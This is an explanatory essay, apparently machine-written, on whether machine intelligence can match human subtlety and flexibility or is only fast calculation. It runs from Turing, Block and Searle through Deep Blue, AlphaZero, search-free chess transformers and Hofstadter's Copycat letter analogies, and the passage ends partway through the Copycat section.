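# Can machine intelligence match the subtlety, suppleness and richness of human thought, or is it only fast calculation?

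## The objection from speed and Kurzweil's answer to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to get machines to do things for which people need intelligence. One of the oldest objections to it is that computers are good only at fast arithmetic, and that no amount of speed will turn calculation into judgement, flexibility or depth. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and prominent forecaster of machine intelligence, accepted much of this objection. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that all machines so far lacked "the essential subtlety of human biological qualities". In the next sentence he forecast that technology would match and then vastly exceed the "refinement and suppleness" of the best human traits.

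### Hardware, then software

Kurzweil's argument starts with computing capacity. Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), an essay by Kurzweil, puts the processing power of the human brain at 20 million billion calculations per second, or 2 × 10^16, and predicts that a $1,000 computer will reach it by around 2020. He extrapolated this figure from regions of the brain that researchers had already simulated. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on tompeters.com, he gave a range of 10^14 to 10^16. Kurzweil believed that computing power per dollar doubled every year, so a hundredfold difference in the estimate would shift the predicted date by less than seven years.

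Others thought the uncertainty was far larger. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described a 1992 workshop at which a minority put the largest computers within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than most people believe, in which case the machines could be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every year, it would take about ten years to close a gap of 1,000 and thirty-three to close a gap of ten billion.

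Kurzweil never claimed that capacity was enough. The Scientific American essay calls it "necessary but not sufficient", and in the interview he said that without the right software "we'll just have very fast calculators". He had already raised the objection himself in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), where he granted that very fast computers would not necessarily lead to human intelligence.

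Kurzweil expected the missing software to come from reverse engineering the brain. Researchers would scan it in increasing detail, work out what each region does and write programs that work on the same principles. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By the end of that decade, he expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He also bet on this against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

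Kurzweil thought the brain was worth copying because it can recognise patterns that depend on "subtle, invariant properties", draw principles from experience, and try things out in imagination. Machines would add exact memory, tireless repetition and the ability to pass a learned skill to another machine at once. But he also wrote that much human thought is "derivative, petty, and circumscribed".

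The third step is the weak one. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning by a group that studies AI forecasts, finds that Kurzweil infers a similar growth in understanding from the yearly doubling of scanning resolution and brain databases. But doubling a scan's resolution does not double a theory's explanatory power. Kurzweil also never compares the pace of software with the pace of hardware in the book, so it doesn't show that the two will arrive together.

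Kurzweil also claims both that machines will acquire the qualities they lacked in 2005 and that they will do so by copying the brain. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. His essay lists other ways to write the software, including hand-written rules, simulated evolution and networks of artificial neurons, but concludes that copying the brain will win in the end.

### More of the same

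In its strongest form, the objection is that subtlety and depth depend on the procedure, which a faster computer doesn't change. If a program runs for an hour and gives a clumsy answer, a machine a thousand times as fast will give the same clumsy answer in 3.6 seconds.

The best-known illustration of the objection comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who expected superhuman machines. He called a human-equivalent mind on a faster clock "weak superhumanity" and thought strong superhumanity would be entirely different. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind sped up enough to get through a thousand years of "doggy living", and to consider whether it would then understand anything that a human does. Presumably it would not, and would only have had more of the thoughts that dogs already have.

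The argument is sound but needs two qualifications. One concerns deadlines. If a program works by examining alternatives and must answer within three minutes, it will examine more of them on a faster machine and may give a better answer as well as an earlier one. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is the standard example. The dog example leaves open whether a move found by such a search shows judgement or only replaces it.

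The other qualification concerns learning. Vinge himself added in a parenthesis that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired before it was run fast. His example assumes that the mind does not change over the years. But a program that learns changes itself in response to its results, and a thousand times as much learning may produce a different program. So the objection holds for a fixed procedure but is much weaker against one that learns.

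### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's replies

This debate is almost as old as the electronic computer. In June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture, *The mind of mechanical man*, at the Royal College of Surgeons of England. He would not accept that machine equals brain until a machine could write a good sonnet or concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it (Jefferson, 1949).

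Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid down much of the theory of computing, answered Jefferson the following year in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which proposed the typed test now called the Turing test. He argued that if the only proof of thought is to feel oneself thinking, then nobody has proof that anybody else thinks. People get round this with a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination of the machine on its own sonnet. The examiner asks why it compared someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine answers that a spring day would not scan. The examiner says that a winter's day would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss a machine as an easy contrivance if it could keep that up.

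Turing also collected what he called arguments from disabilities, which claim that machines will never be kind, have a sense of humour, learn from experience, use words properly, show as much diversity of behaviour as a man, or do something really new. He thought people reached these conclusions by generalising from the machines they had met, each of which served one narrow purpose and was useless for a slightly different one. That explanation has aged well, but his reply that the complaint about diversity was only a complaint about small storage has aged less well. A large store can hold an enormous variety of canned responses, which few people would call variety of thought.

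The argument from informality of behaviour comes closest to the worry about flexibility. No rule book can cover what a person should do in every situation. A driver may have rules for red and green lights, for example, but none for a faulty signal that shows both together. Turing agreed that no such book is possible, but denied that this shows people are not machines. He distinguished rules that someone consciously obeys from laws that govern how a body behaves, and argued that a lack of such rules is no evidence that there are no such laws. To show that fixed laws can produce behaviour in which no observer can find the rule, he described a small program of his on the Manchester computer. Given one sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to work out from these replies what it would do with an untried number.

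Parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and Turing thought it probably unnecessary to make them any faster. The problem, he thought, was programming. He reckoned that sixty people working at his own rate, about a thousand digits of program a day, might finish the job in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Since that was impractical, he suggested building a program like a child's mind and educating it, though its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside. Turing had therefore proposed a way to get the software without a map of the brain half a century before Kurzweil's book.

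### One machine, any program

Turing could treat programming as nearly the whole problem because of a property called universality. A table can completely describe any machine that jumps from one definite state to another, such as a wheel that clicks round through three positions. For each state and input, the table gives the next state and the output. A digital computer with enough memory and time can store any such table and follow it, so one computer can imitate every machine of this kind. Turing wrote that, apart from "considerations of speed", nobody needs to design different machines for different computations.

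Whether a computer can do a task then depends on whether a program for it exists. Speed determines only how long the answer takes, though this matters in practice because some programs would take billions of years to finish. The objector is therefore right that subtlety doesn't come from speed. But "it only calculates" describes the hardware. The same additions and comparisons can run a payroll or simulate a storm, and the description applies equally to both. According to Turing's friend Robin Gandy, the 1950 paper was partly propaganda, meant to persuade people that computers were "not merely calculating engines".

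Universality does not show that thought is a computation. The philosopher Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Godel* that it is not. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic contains a formula that the system cannot prove, and Lucas held that a human mind can see that the formula is true. Turing had already answered a version of this argument. He accepted that every particular machine has such limits, but replied that nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of them. Another objection is that the nervous system varies continuously, while a digital computer jumps between states. Turing replied that a close enough imitation would do. If asked for the value of pi, a digital computer imitating a continuous machine could choose at random among numbers close to 3.14, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two apart.

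These replies remove objections but don't prove that machines can match human thought, and the people involved knew it. At a discussion in Manchester in October 1949, recorded in surviving notes titled *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, a speaker named Newman said that logic could not solve the problem and that people would have to work on it by experiment.

The other gap is practical, because even if a program for human thought exists, the theory does not imply that anyone can find it. Kurzweil's answer is to reverse engineer the brain. If the brain is a kind of computer, every human brain already runs a copy of the program, and the task is to read it.

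### Block's lookup table

Turing's test is based only on a machine's output. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses an example to argue that output cannot be enough to show intelligence. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large, well-funded team writing down every one in which the second speaker's contributions make sense. To keep that speaker's character consistent, the team might always answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

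The machine stores the whole list. When the judge types a first sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. The judge types again, and the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth. This continues for the hour. The machine's replies are as sensible as the team could make them, whatever the judge says, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

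Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but the grandmasters came up with them. So the same behaviour can come from an intelligent or an unintelligent process, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it was produced. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes this conclusion and holds that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its inner workings.

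Such a table would be too large to build, even if it covered only short conversations of 1,000 characters, or about 200 words. With an alphabet of 30 symbols (the letters, a space and three punctuation marks), there are 30^1000 possible strings of that length. Since 30 is about 10^1.477, the table would need about 10^1477 entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

Most of those strings are gibberish, so that count overstates the size of the table needed. But if sensible English leaves only two plausible choices for each character, and the table needs branches only for the judge's half of the text, there are still 2^500 branches, or about 10^150. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts by words instead and reaches 10^400 entries for conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. Faster or bigger hardware would barely help. A million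 times the capacity would let the original table cover only about four more characters.

Block knew this. He estimated 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation and replied that the machine needed only to be logically possible, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition of intelligence. That seems right. But Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, asks how long a test such a device could pass in the actual universe, and concludes that it could not pass a Turing test. His point is more useful for judging a real machine. If a machine sustains a long conversation that nobody scripted, it must be working out its replies from something much smaller than the set of all conversations, not looking them up.

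The arithmetic rules out a machine that answers purely from memory, but not one that uses shallow tricks that happen to suit the judge. Block himself suggested a hybrid that combines a modest table with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist of the 1960s. That program, about two hundred lines long, picked out key words such as "father" and turned the user's own sentences into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

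### What neural networks and language models are

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier units by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. A training program sets the weights. The network produces an output for an example, a formula measures the error, and the training program adjusts each weight to make the error slightly smaller. It repeats this over a huge number of examples. The idea originally came from neurons, and the Scientific American essay describes such networks as resting on "simplified mathematical models of mammalian neurons", but they only loosely resemble the parts of a brain and copy very little about how anyone thinks. Every step is arithmetic, and computing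 speed matters a great deal, but much of that speed is used to change the program, which Vinge's example of the dog does not cover.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. In training, it takes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, roughly a word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next piece more probable. To write, the model picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Many models now write out intermediate steps before answering and can operate other software. Fluency alone is weaker evidence of thought than it seems. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes knowledge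 of a language's rules and patterns from the ability to use the language in real situations, and warns against taking the first as evidence of good thinking.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) explains what would count against the idea that a language model is a compressed version of Block's table. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give you 13 × 12, whereas a procedure for multiplying can. The same paper notes that large models can store individual training examples. But *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a model that first memorised answers, then learned a general method for computing them, and then discarded what it had memorised. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) surveys the models' behaviour and internal mechanisms and concludes, with some qualifications, that they are more than approximate lookup tables. Models therefore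 memorise some things and compute others, so anyone who wants to credit a model with thought has to check which it did in the case at hand.

### Subtlety, suppleness and richness

Kurzweil used "subtlety" and "suppleness" without defining them, which makes it easy to keep denying indefinitely that a machine has these qualities. Each term needs a definition that a machine could fail to meet.

Subtlety means responding correctly to small differences that matter, such as a shade of tone or a slight weakness in a chess position. The natural test uses pairs of cases that are almost alike. In some pairs the difference should change the answer, as between a summer's day and a winter's day in a love poem, and in others it should not. A system fails if it ignores every small change or if any small change can lead it to a wrong answer.

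Suppleness, or flexibility, is the ability to adapt to a changed or unfamiliar situation without being told how. To test it, an experimenter changes the task without explaining the new rules and counts how many attempts the system needs to adapt. Counting attempts instead of seconds avoids mistaking fast processing for fast learning.

Richness is range and variety of thought, including original connections between distant things and knowledge drawn from experience. It is the hardest of the three qualities to measure because no single answer can show it. A tester has to collect many pieces of work, check how far they repeat one another or their sources, and ask competent judges about the rest. Block used "richness" for a quality of information processing that his machine lacked, and admitted that he could not say much about what it was. Here the word refers to the thought that shows in the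 work. Showing how the system produced that work takes separate evidence.

All three describe performance, meaning what a system can do, rather than experience, meaning whether it feels anything while doing it. Jefferson's demand combined the two, so a perfect sonnet would have met only half of it. Kurzweil separated them. The Scientific American essay concedes that no objective test can settle whether a machine is conscious, and adds that the answer will make no difference to how the machine behaves. If that is right, no result in chess, conversation or mathematics can show that a machine feels anything, and any lack of feeling cannot be what makes a machine play or write badly.

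## Chess from Deep Blue to networks that do not search

Fast calculation had its most famous success in May 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Many people had taken strong chess as proof of judgement and imagination, but Deep Blue played it by examining about 200 million positions a second. Later programs play better while examining far fewer positions, so chess is a good test of how much of the skill comes from speed.

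### How Deep Blue chose a move

A chess program treats the future of a game as a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch leading to a new position. The program follows the branches to some depth and scores each position at the end. It then works back towards the root, giving each earlier position the highest of the scores below it if the program is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is, since the opponent will also choose well. It plays the move with the highest score.

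A chess program can skip most of the tree. Suppose it has found that moving a knight keeps the game level. It then considers a bishop move and finds a reply that wins the program's queen for nothing. The bishop move is already worse than the knight move, so the program can skip every other reply to it. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. It never changes the final score, and it skips the most positions when the program looks at the strongest moves first. In the ideal case, the program examines only about the square root of the full number of positions.

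The search follows few lines of play to the end of the game, so the program also needs a way to score unfinished positions. Deep Blue's chess knowledge went into this scoring function. The philosopher John Searle reported in The New York Review of Books in 1999 that it used about 8,000 factors, including the mobility of the pieces and the position of the pawns. In slides for the Hot Chips engineering conference, Deep Blue's designers said they aimed to put every evaluation term from chess books on the chip, with extra terms for every known weakness of computer players.

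The 1997 Deep Blue got its speed from 480 custom chips (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*). At 200 million positions a second, it could search 36 billion positions in three minutes. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a full tree has about 35^d positions at a depth of d half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side). Since 35^7 is about 64 billion, the machine could not quite have covered seven half-moves without pruning. Ideal pruning cuts the number of positions to roughly its square root, which doubles the depth the machine can reach. That leaves about 11 billion positions at 13 half-moves and 64 billion at 14, so 36 billion positions reach between 13 and 14 half-moves, or nearly seven moves by each player.

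The real machine seems to have come close to this. *DB Presentation (sorry about format)* (Cracraft, 2005), a set of slides on the designers' paper, gives a lower average of 126 million positions a second for the longer searches. The lower speed reduces the search depth by only about a quarter of a half-move. *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, an archived encyclopedia article, puts the typical depth at six to eight moves. In some lines the search went to twenty moves or more, because the program followed forcing sequences much further than quiet ones.

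Searching one half-move deeper takes about six times as much work, so speed brings diminishing returns. The encyclopedia article cites an estimate that each extra half-move adds 50 to 70 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 per cent. Doubling the speed would then add only 20 to 27 points. One of Hsu's original goals was to see what would happen if an earlier chess machine ran a thousand times faster. By the same estimate, it would search about four half-moves deeper and gain 200 to 270 points.

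Speed had also failed in 1996, when Kasparov beat an earlier Deep Blue 4–2. That version examined 100 million positions a second, according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a magazine article from the following year. Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, judged its search acceptable after the defeat and spent most of the time before the rematch on its evaluation of positions. Going from a 4–2 loss to a 3½–2½ win corresponds to a swing of about 180 Elo points, far more than a doubling of speed should give. Six games are too few to make that figure reliable, but it fits the builders' view that the weakness was in the evaluation.

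### What Kasparov thought he saw

In the first game of the 1996 match, Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where Kasparov could take it. He wrote in *Time* that March that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table". He later learned that the machine had calculated far enough ahead to win the pawn back six moves later, so for Deep Blue the move was not a sacrifice. He wondered whether a move is intelligent if a computer makes it for completely different reasons from a person's. He concluded that he had seen some intelligence, but of "an inefficient, inflexible kind".

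The 1997 rematch unsettled Kasparov more. In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns with its queen and instead played a quiet bishop move that shut down his counterplay. To Kasparov, this looked like a strong human player's sense of danger, and he suspected that a person had intervened. IBM denied it and later published the machine's records. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) recount in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that some of the 1997 moves seemed genuinely creative to him.

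The bishop move was subtle, and it came from a search that used a hand-built formula to score positions. A world champion who had every reason to look closely could not tell from the moves alone whether human thought or machine search had produced them. This is a real example of Block's point that the same behaviour can come from different processes.

### How people find a move

In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described two ways of finding a chess move. A player can count out the alternatives, or can see at once which part of the board matters and count out only what might happen there. Dreyfus argued that programs could only count out, and that seeing where to look depends on a sense of the whole situation that nobody can write down as rules. His critics were delighted when he lost to a program called Mac Hack, but he protested that he had never said a computer couldn't play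 chess.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. When the positions came from the middle of real games, the master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master lost his advantage. Chase and Simon concluded that he saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, while the beginner saw single pieces. They thought a master might know some 50,000 chunks. The study had only three subjects, and later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, but the main finding has held up.

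Simon and Dreyfus drew opposite conclusions from this kind of skill. Simon, one of the founders of AI, thought of a chunk as a pattern that a computer could store and recognise. Dreyfus thought that rules could not capture expert perception. The experiment does not settle their disagreement, because it shows what masters recognise but not how else a machine might come to recognise it.

People also calculate when they play. In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot's studies of players thinking aloud suggested that grandmasters look hardly any further ahead than club players, and psychologists argued about this for decades. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game, a version of four-in-a-row, to estimate from people's moves how far ahead they had planned. They modelled players as searching a small tree and scoring positions by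 simple features, and tested the model against response times and eye movements. Stronger players planned further ahead and remembered the board better, so expertise improved their perception as well as their planning.

But a good human player examines only a few hundred positions, by Searle's estimate, so Deep Blue examined something like a hundred million times as many.

Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, which proved Douglas Hofstadter wrong. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist had speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. When asked for a game, it might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." At the time, it was natural to think that a program could reach the top only by playing as humans did.

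### Searle's Chess Room

In his 1999 review of Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Searle denied that Deep Blue had played chess at all. He argued that Kasparov was consciously studying a position and making plans, while the machine was shuffling symbols that meant nothing to it and could just as well have stood for dance steps.

Searle adapted his 1980 argument to chess. In the original, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions. In the chess version, a man who has never learned the game sits in a locked room with a rule book. He receives symbols that, unknown to him, describe chess positions, looks up what to do, and hands back symbols that represent moves. With a good enough book he wins, but he still understands nothing of chess. Searle concluded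 that no computer understands chess merely because it runs a chess program.

Kurzweil replied in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed that May. He wrote that the man is only the central processor, one small part of a system, and that the understanding is spread across the program and the notes the man makes while following it. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. He also found it unrealistic to imagine a man doing this, and for Deep Blue he was right, since at one position a second the man would need more than 1,100 years to choose a single move. Searle answered that he had never supposed anyone could carry out all the steps. He argued that if the man has no way to get from the symbols to their meaning, neither the rest of the room nor billions of further steps will give him one.

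Kurzweil and Searle also disagreed over what Kurzweil had said. Kurzweil insisted that he had used Deep Blue as a contrast to human thinking. Searle replied by quoting Kurzweil's book, which suggested that Deep Blue "was indeed thinking through the implications of each move and countermove".

Much of Searle's case concerns experience. He assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, so no chess result could count against him. He also argued that neural networks do not answer his objection, because an ordinary symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a network can. Kurzweil's reply that the whole system understands chess is reasonable if understanding means being able to use the information in a position, but it does not show that the system is conscious of the game.

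Searle also made a claim about performance when he wrote that the real competition was between Kasparov and a team of engineers and programmers. This was a largely fair description of Deep Blue, because people had decided what makes a position good and the machine applied their criteria at enormous speed. It would not be a fair description of a program that worked out its own criteria.

### AlphaZero learns to evaluate

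DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built such a program eighteen years later. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which starts with the rules of a game and learns the rest by playing against itself. It has no opening book, human games or list of features.

It is built around one neural network, which takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, written p, and a number v that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's weights are random at first, so the moves in the early games make little sense.

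Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of play, favouring moves that have a high probability according to the network, have led to good positions so far and have seldom been tried in previous simulations. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the running averages of the moves that led there. Moves that keep scoring well are visited more often. The program then picks a move at random, with probability in proportion to each move's visits, and does the same for the other side.

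When a game is over, the training program adjusts the weights to make this quantity smaller for the positions that occurred in it:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result, so (z − v)² is small if the network predicted it well. The symbol π stands for the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and −π · log p is small if the network had already given high probability to the moves the search visited most. The last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large. The network therefore learns to predict immediately what the search took 800 simulations to find. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the search results then provide better training targets for the network.

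AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself. Google used 5,000 of its specialised chips to play the games and 64 more to train the network. After four hours AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, which worked much like Deep Blue. After training, AlphaZero played Stockfish 100 times at a minute a move, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, nearly 900 times as many.

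There are two reasons for caution here. First, the match conditions may not have suited Stockfish, which had only a gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed time for every move. The team later published a longer match in *Science* (2018), with more usual time limits and more memory, and AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Second, the number of positions searched understates how much arithmetic AlphaZero did, because passing a position through a large network takes vastly more multiplication than adding up Stockfish's list of features. AlphaZero used its arithmetic to judge each position and to decide which ones to look at. Silver and colleagues call this "arguably a more 'human-like' approach".

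If AlphaZero's 44 million training games averaged 100 half-moves, it ran about 3.5 trillion simulations while learning chess. Deep Blue could have examined that many positions in about five hours, but it would have been no better at chess afterwards, because nothing in it changed as a result of a search. In this respect Deep Blue resembled Vinge's speeded-up dog, while AlphaZero used the results of its searches to adjust its own network.

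Learned evaluation also succeeded where hand-built evaluation had not. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes the board game Go as so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked, and knowledge of the game had to be learned. AlphaZero used the same method to master Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

AlphaZero independently found the twelve openings that people play most often. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could find many human chess concepts in the network's internal activity, even though it had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded playing like a person.

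### Grandmaster blitz without search

AlphaZero still searched, so its results do not show how well a program can play by evaluation alone. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested evaluation without search in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took ten million human games from the website Lichess and had a newer version of Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with a twentieth of a second for each move. This gave them 15.3 billion examples, and they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimates. The largest version had 270 million weights.

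To play, the network rates each legal move and the program plays the one rated highest, without examining the moves that could follow. This takes about 30 evaluations a move, compared with billions for Deep Blue. In blitz games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves.

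A lookup table could not have done this, because nearly every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data.

Search still adds a great deal. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, including AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's ideas. The ratings below use the tournament's own scale, so they are not comparable to the 2895 rating against people.

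| Program | Network only | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | none used |
| Stockfish 16, as used to label the data | none | 2711 |

Evaluation alone makes a very strong chess player by human standards, and adding even a modest search makes a much stronger one. With only 400 simulations a move, AlphaZero and Leela gained 440 to 480 rating points over their own networks playing without search, which means scoring about 93 per cent against them.

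The network rated 2895 against people on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network was also bad at finishing games. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between plans and fail to win. The researchers had Stockfish check such positions and choose the move, so the last stage of some won games did use search.

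Training the network also depended on calculation. Stockfish spent the equivalent of 8,864 days, about 24 years, labelling the data, and the network learned to approximate the results of those searches. It may even look ahead internally, since "without search" means only that nobody programmed a search into the player. Ruoss and colleagues note that successive layers could carry out successive steps of a search, and Lomasov and colleagues cite evidence of learned look-ahead in another chess network.

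### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AlphaZero contains ideas that strong players can learn. If its judgement were just a compressed record of calculation, people might get nothing from it except a list of good moves.

The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it had considered and rejected. For each comparison, they looked for a direction in the network's internal activity along which the preferred line scored higher at every step, using as few of the network's units as possible. They treated each direction as a candidate concept. They kept a candidate only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero solve new examples, and only if AlphaZero's own games explained it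 better than human games did. The test with the weaker version removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

Four grandmasters took part, all of them current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Three of them improved from 0 to 5, 4 to 7, and 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent).

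One of the puzzles is about as subtle as chess gets. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, Black pushed a pawn one square to drive it away, and the bishop retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The resulting position differed only in the placement of Black's pawn, but that change lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, a sacrifice that loses when the pawn is on its old square.

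The study is small, and Schut and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. But grandmasters look for strange moves all the time, and the puzzles in the last stage were new to them. They probably learned something about chess from AlphaZero, which had not learned the game from people.

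### A skill for one game

None of these programs shows much suppleness. AlphaZero's method is general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. The chess network cannot play shogi, and the shogi network needed 24 million training games of its own. The method also requires exact rules, a perfect simulation of every move and an unambiguous result, which few situations outside games provide.

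Smaller changes to the game also weaken the transformer's play. Chess960 keeps the rules of chess but shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, and a person who plays chess can play it at once. According to Lomasov and colleagues, the transformer's play falls towards amateur level in Chess960. They also trained simple detectors to find human concepts, such as control of the centre, in the network's activity. Detectors trained on ordinary chess did worse on Chess960 positions, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. They infer that the network relies on memorised patterns. Drops of this size are not enough to support that conclusion, since they may partly reflect the detectors, but the fall in playing strength clearly shows that the network fails to adapt.

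Chess machines learned to recognise subtle patterns without reverse engineering the brain, which is where Kurzweil expected that ability to come from. AlphaZero's designers took little from the study of minds beyond the loose analogy between network units and neurons and the old idea that a player should examine only promising moves. The program developed its judgement by playing 44 million games against itself, which would take a person about 12,000 years at ten games a day.

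## Copycat and the test of letter analogies

The chess programs acquired fine judgement but none of the flexibility that lets a person cope when the game is changed. Douglas Hofstadter, whose forecast about chess was later proved wrong by Deep Blue, thought this flexibility was the core of human thought, and from 1983 he tried to write it into a program. He and Melanie Mitchell, then his doctoral student, called it Copycat. It only solves analogies between short strings of letters. It is almost the opposite of Deep Blue, because it works from a theory of how people see likeness and needs very little computing.

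### What counts as the same change

If *abc* changes to *abd*, how would you change *ijk* in the same way? Almost everyone answers *ijl*, because the natural description of the first change is "replace the rightmost letter by the next letter of the alphabet". But other descriptions fit the example just as well. "Replace the rightmost letter by *d*" gives *ijd*, and "replace every *c* by *d*" leaves *ijk* unchanged. Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, jokes that during the Pleistocene, tigers would have eaten anyone who truly preferred *ijd*. But nobody can prove an answer correct, so the standard is what people find convincing.

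The problems get harder when the usual rule fits the new string badly:

| String to change | Usual rule applied literally | More flexible answer | What has to give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ijk* | *ijl* | none needed | nothing |
| *iijjkk* | *iijjkl* | *iijjll* | a letter becomes a group of letters |
| *kji* | *kjj* | *lji* or *kjh* | right becomes left, or "next" becomes "previous" |
| *mrrjjj* | *mrrjjk* | *mrrkkk* or *mrrjjjj* | a letter becomes a group, or alphabetical order becomes group length |
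| *xyz* | impossible | *wyz* | right becomes left and "next" becomes "previous" |

The rule fails on *xyz* because nothing comes after *z*. Most people answer *xya*, treating the alphabet as a circle. Hofstadter and Mitchell ruled that out because they wanted to study how a solver gets out of a dead end. Some people then fall back on *xyd*, and some drop the *z* and answer *xy*.

The answer *wyz* comes from noticing that *abc* starts the alphabet and *xyz* ends it. Changing *abc* to *abd* moves the letter furthest from *a* one step further away, from *c* to *d*. The mirror image of that change moves the letter furthest from *z* one step further away, from *x* to *w*. This answer preserves the whole structure of the first change, whereas *xyd* keeps only the letter *d*. Many people who would never have thought of *wyz* find it the best answer once they see it.

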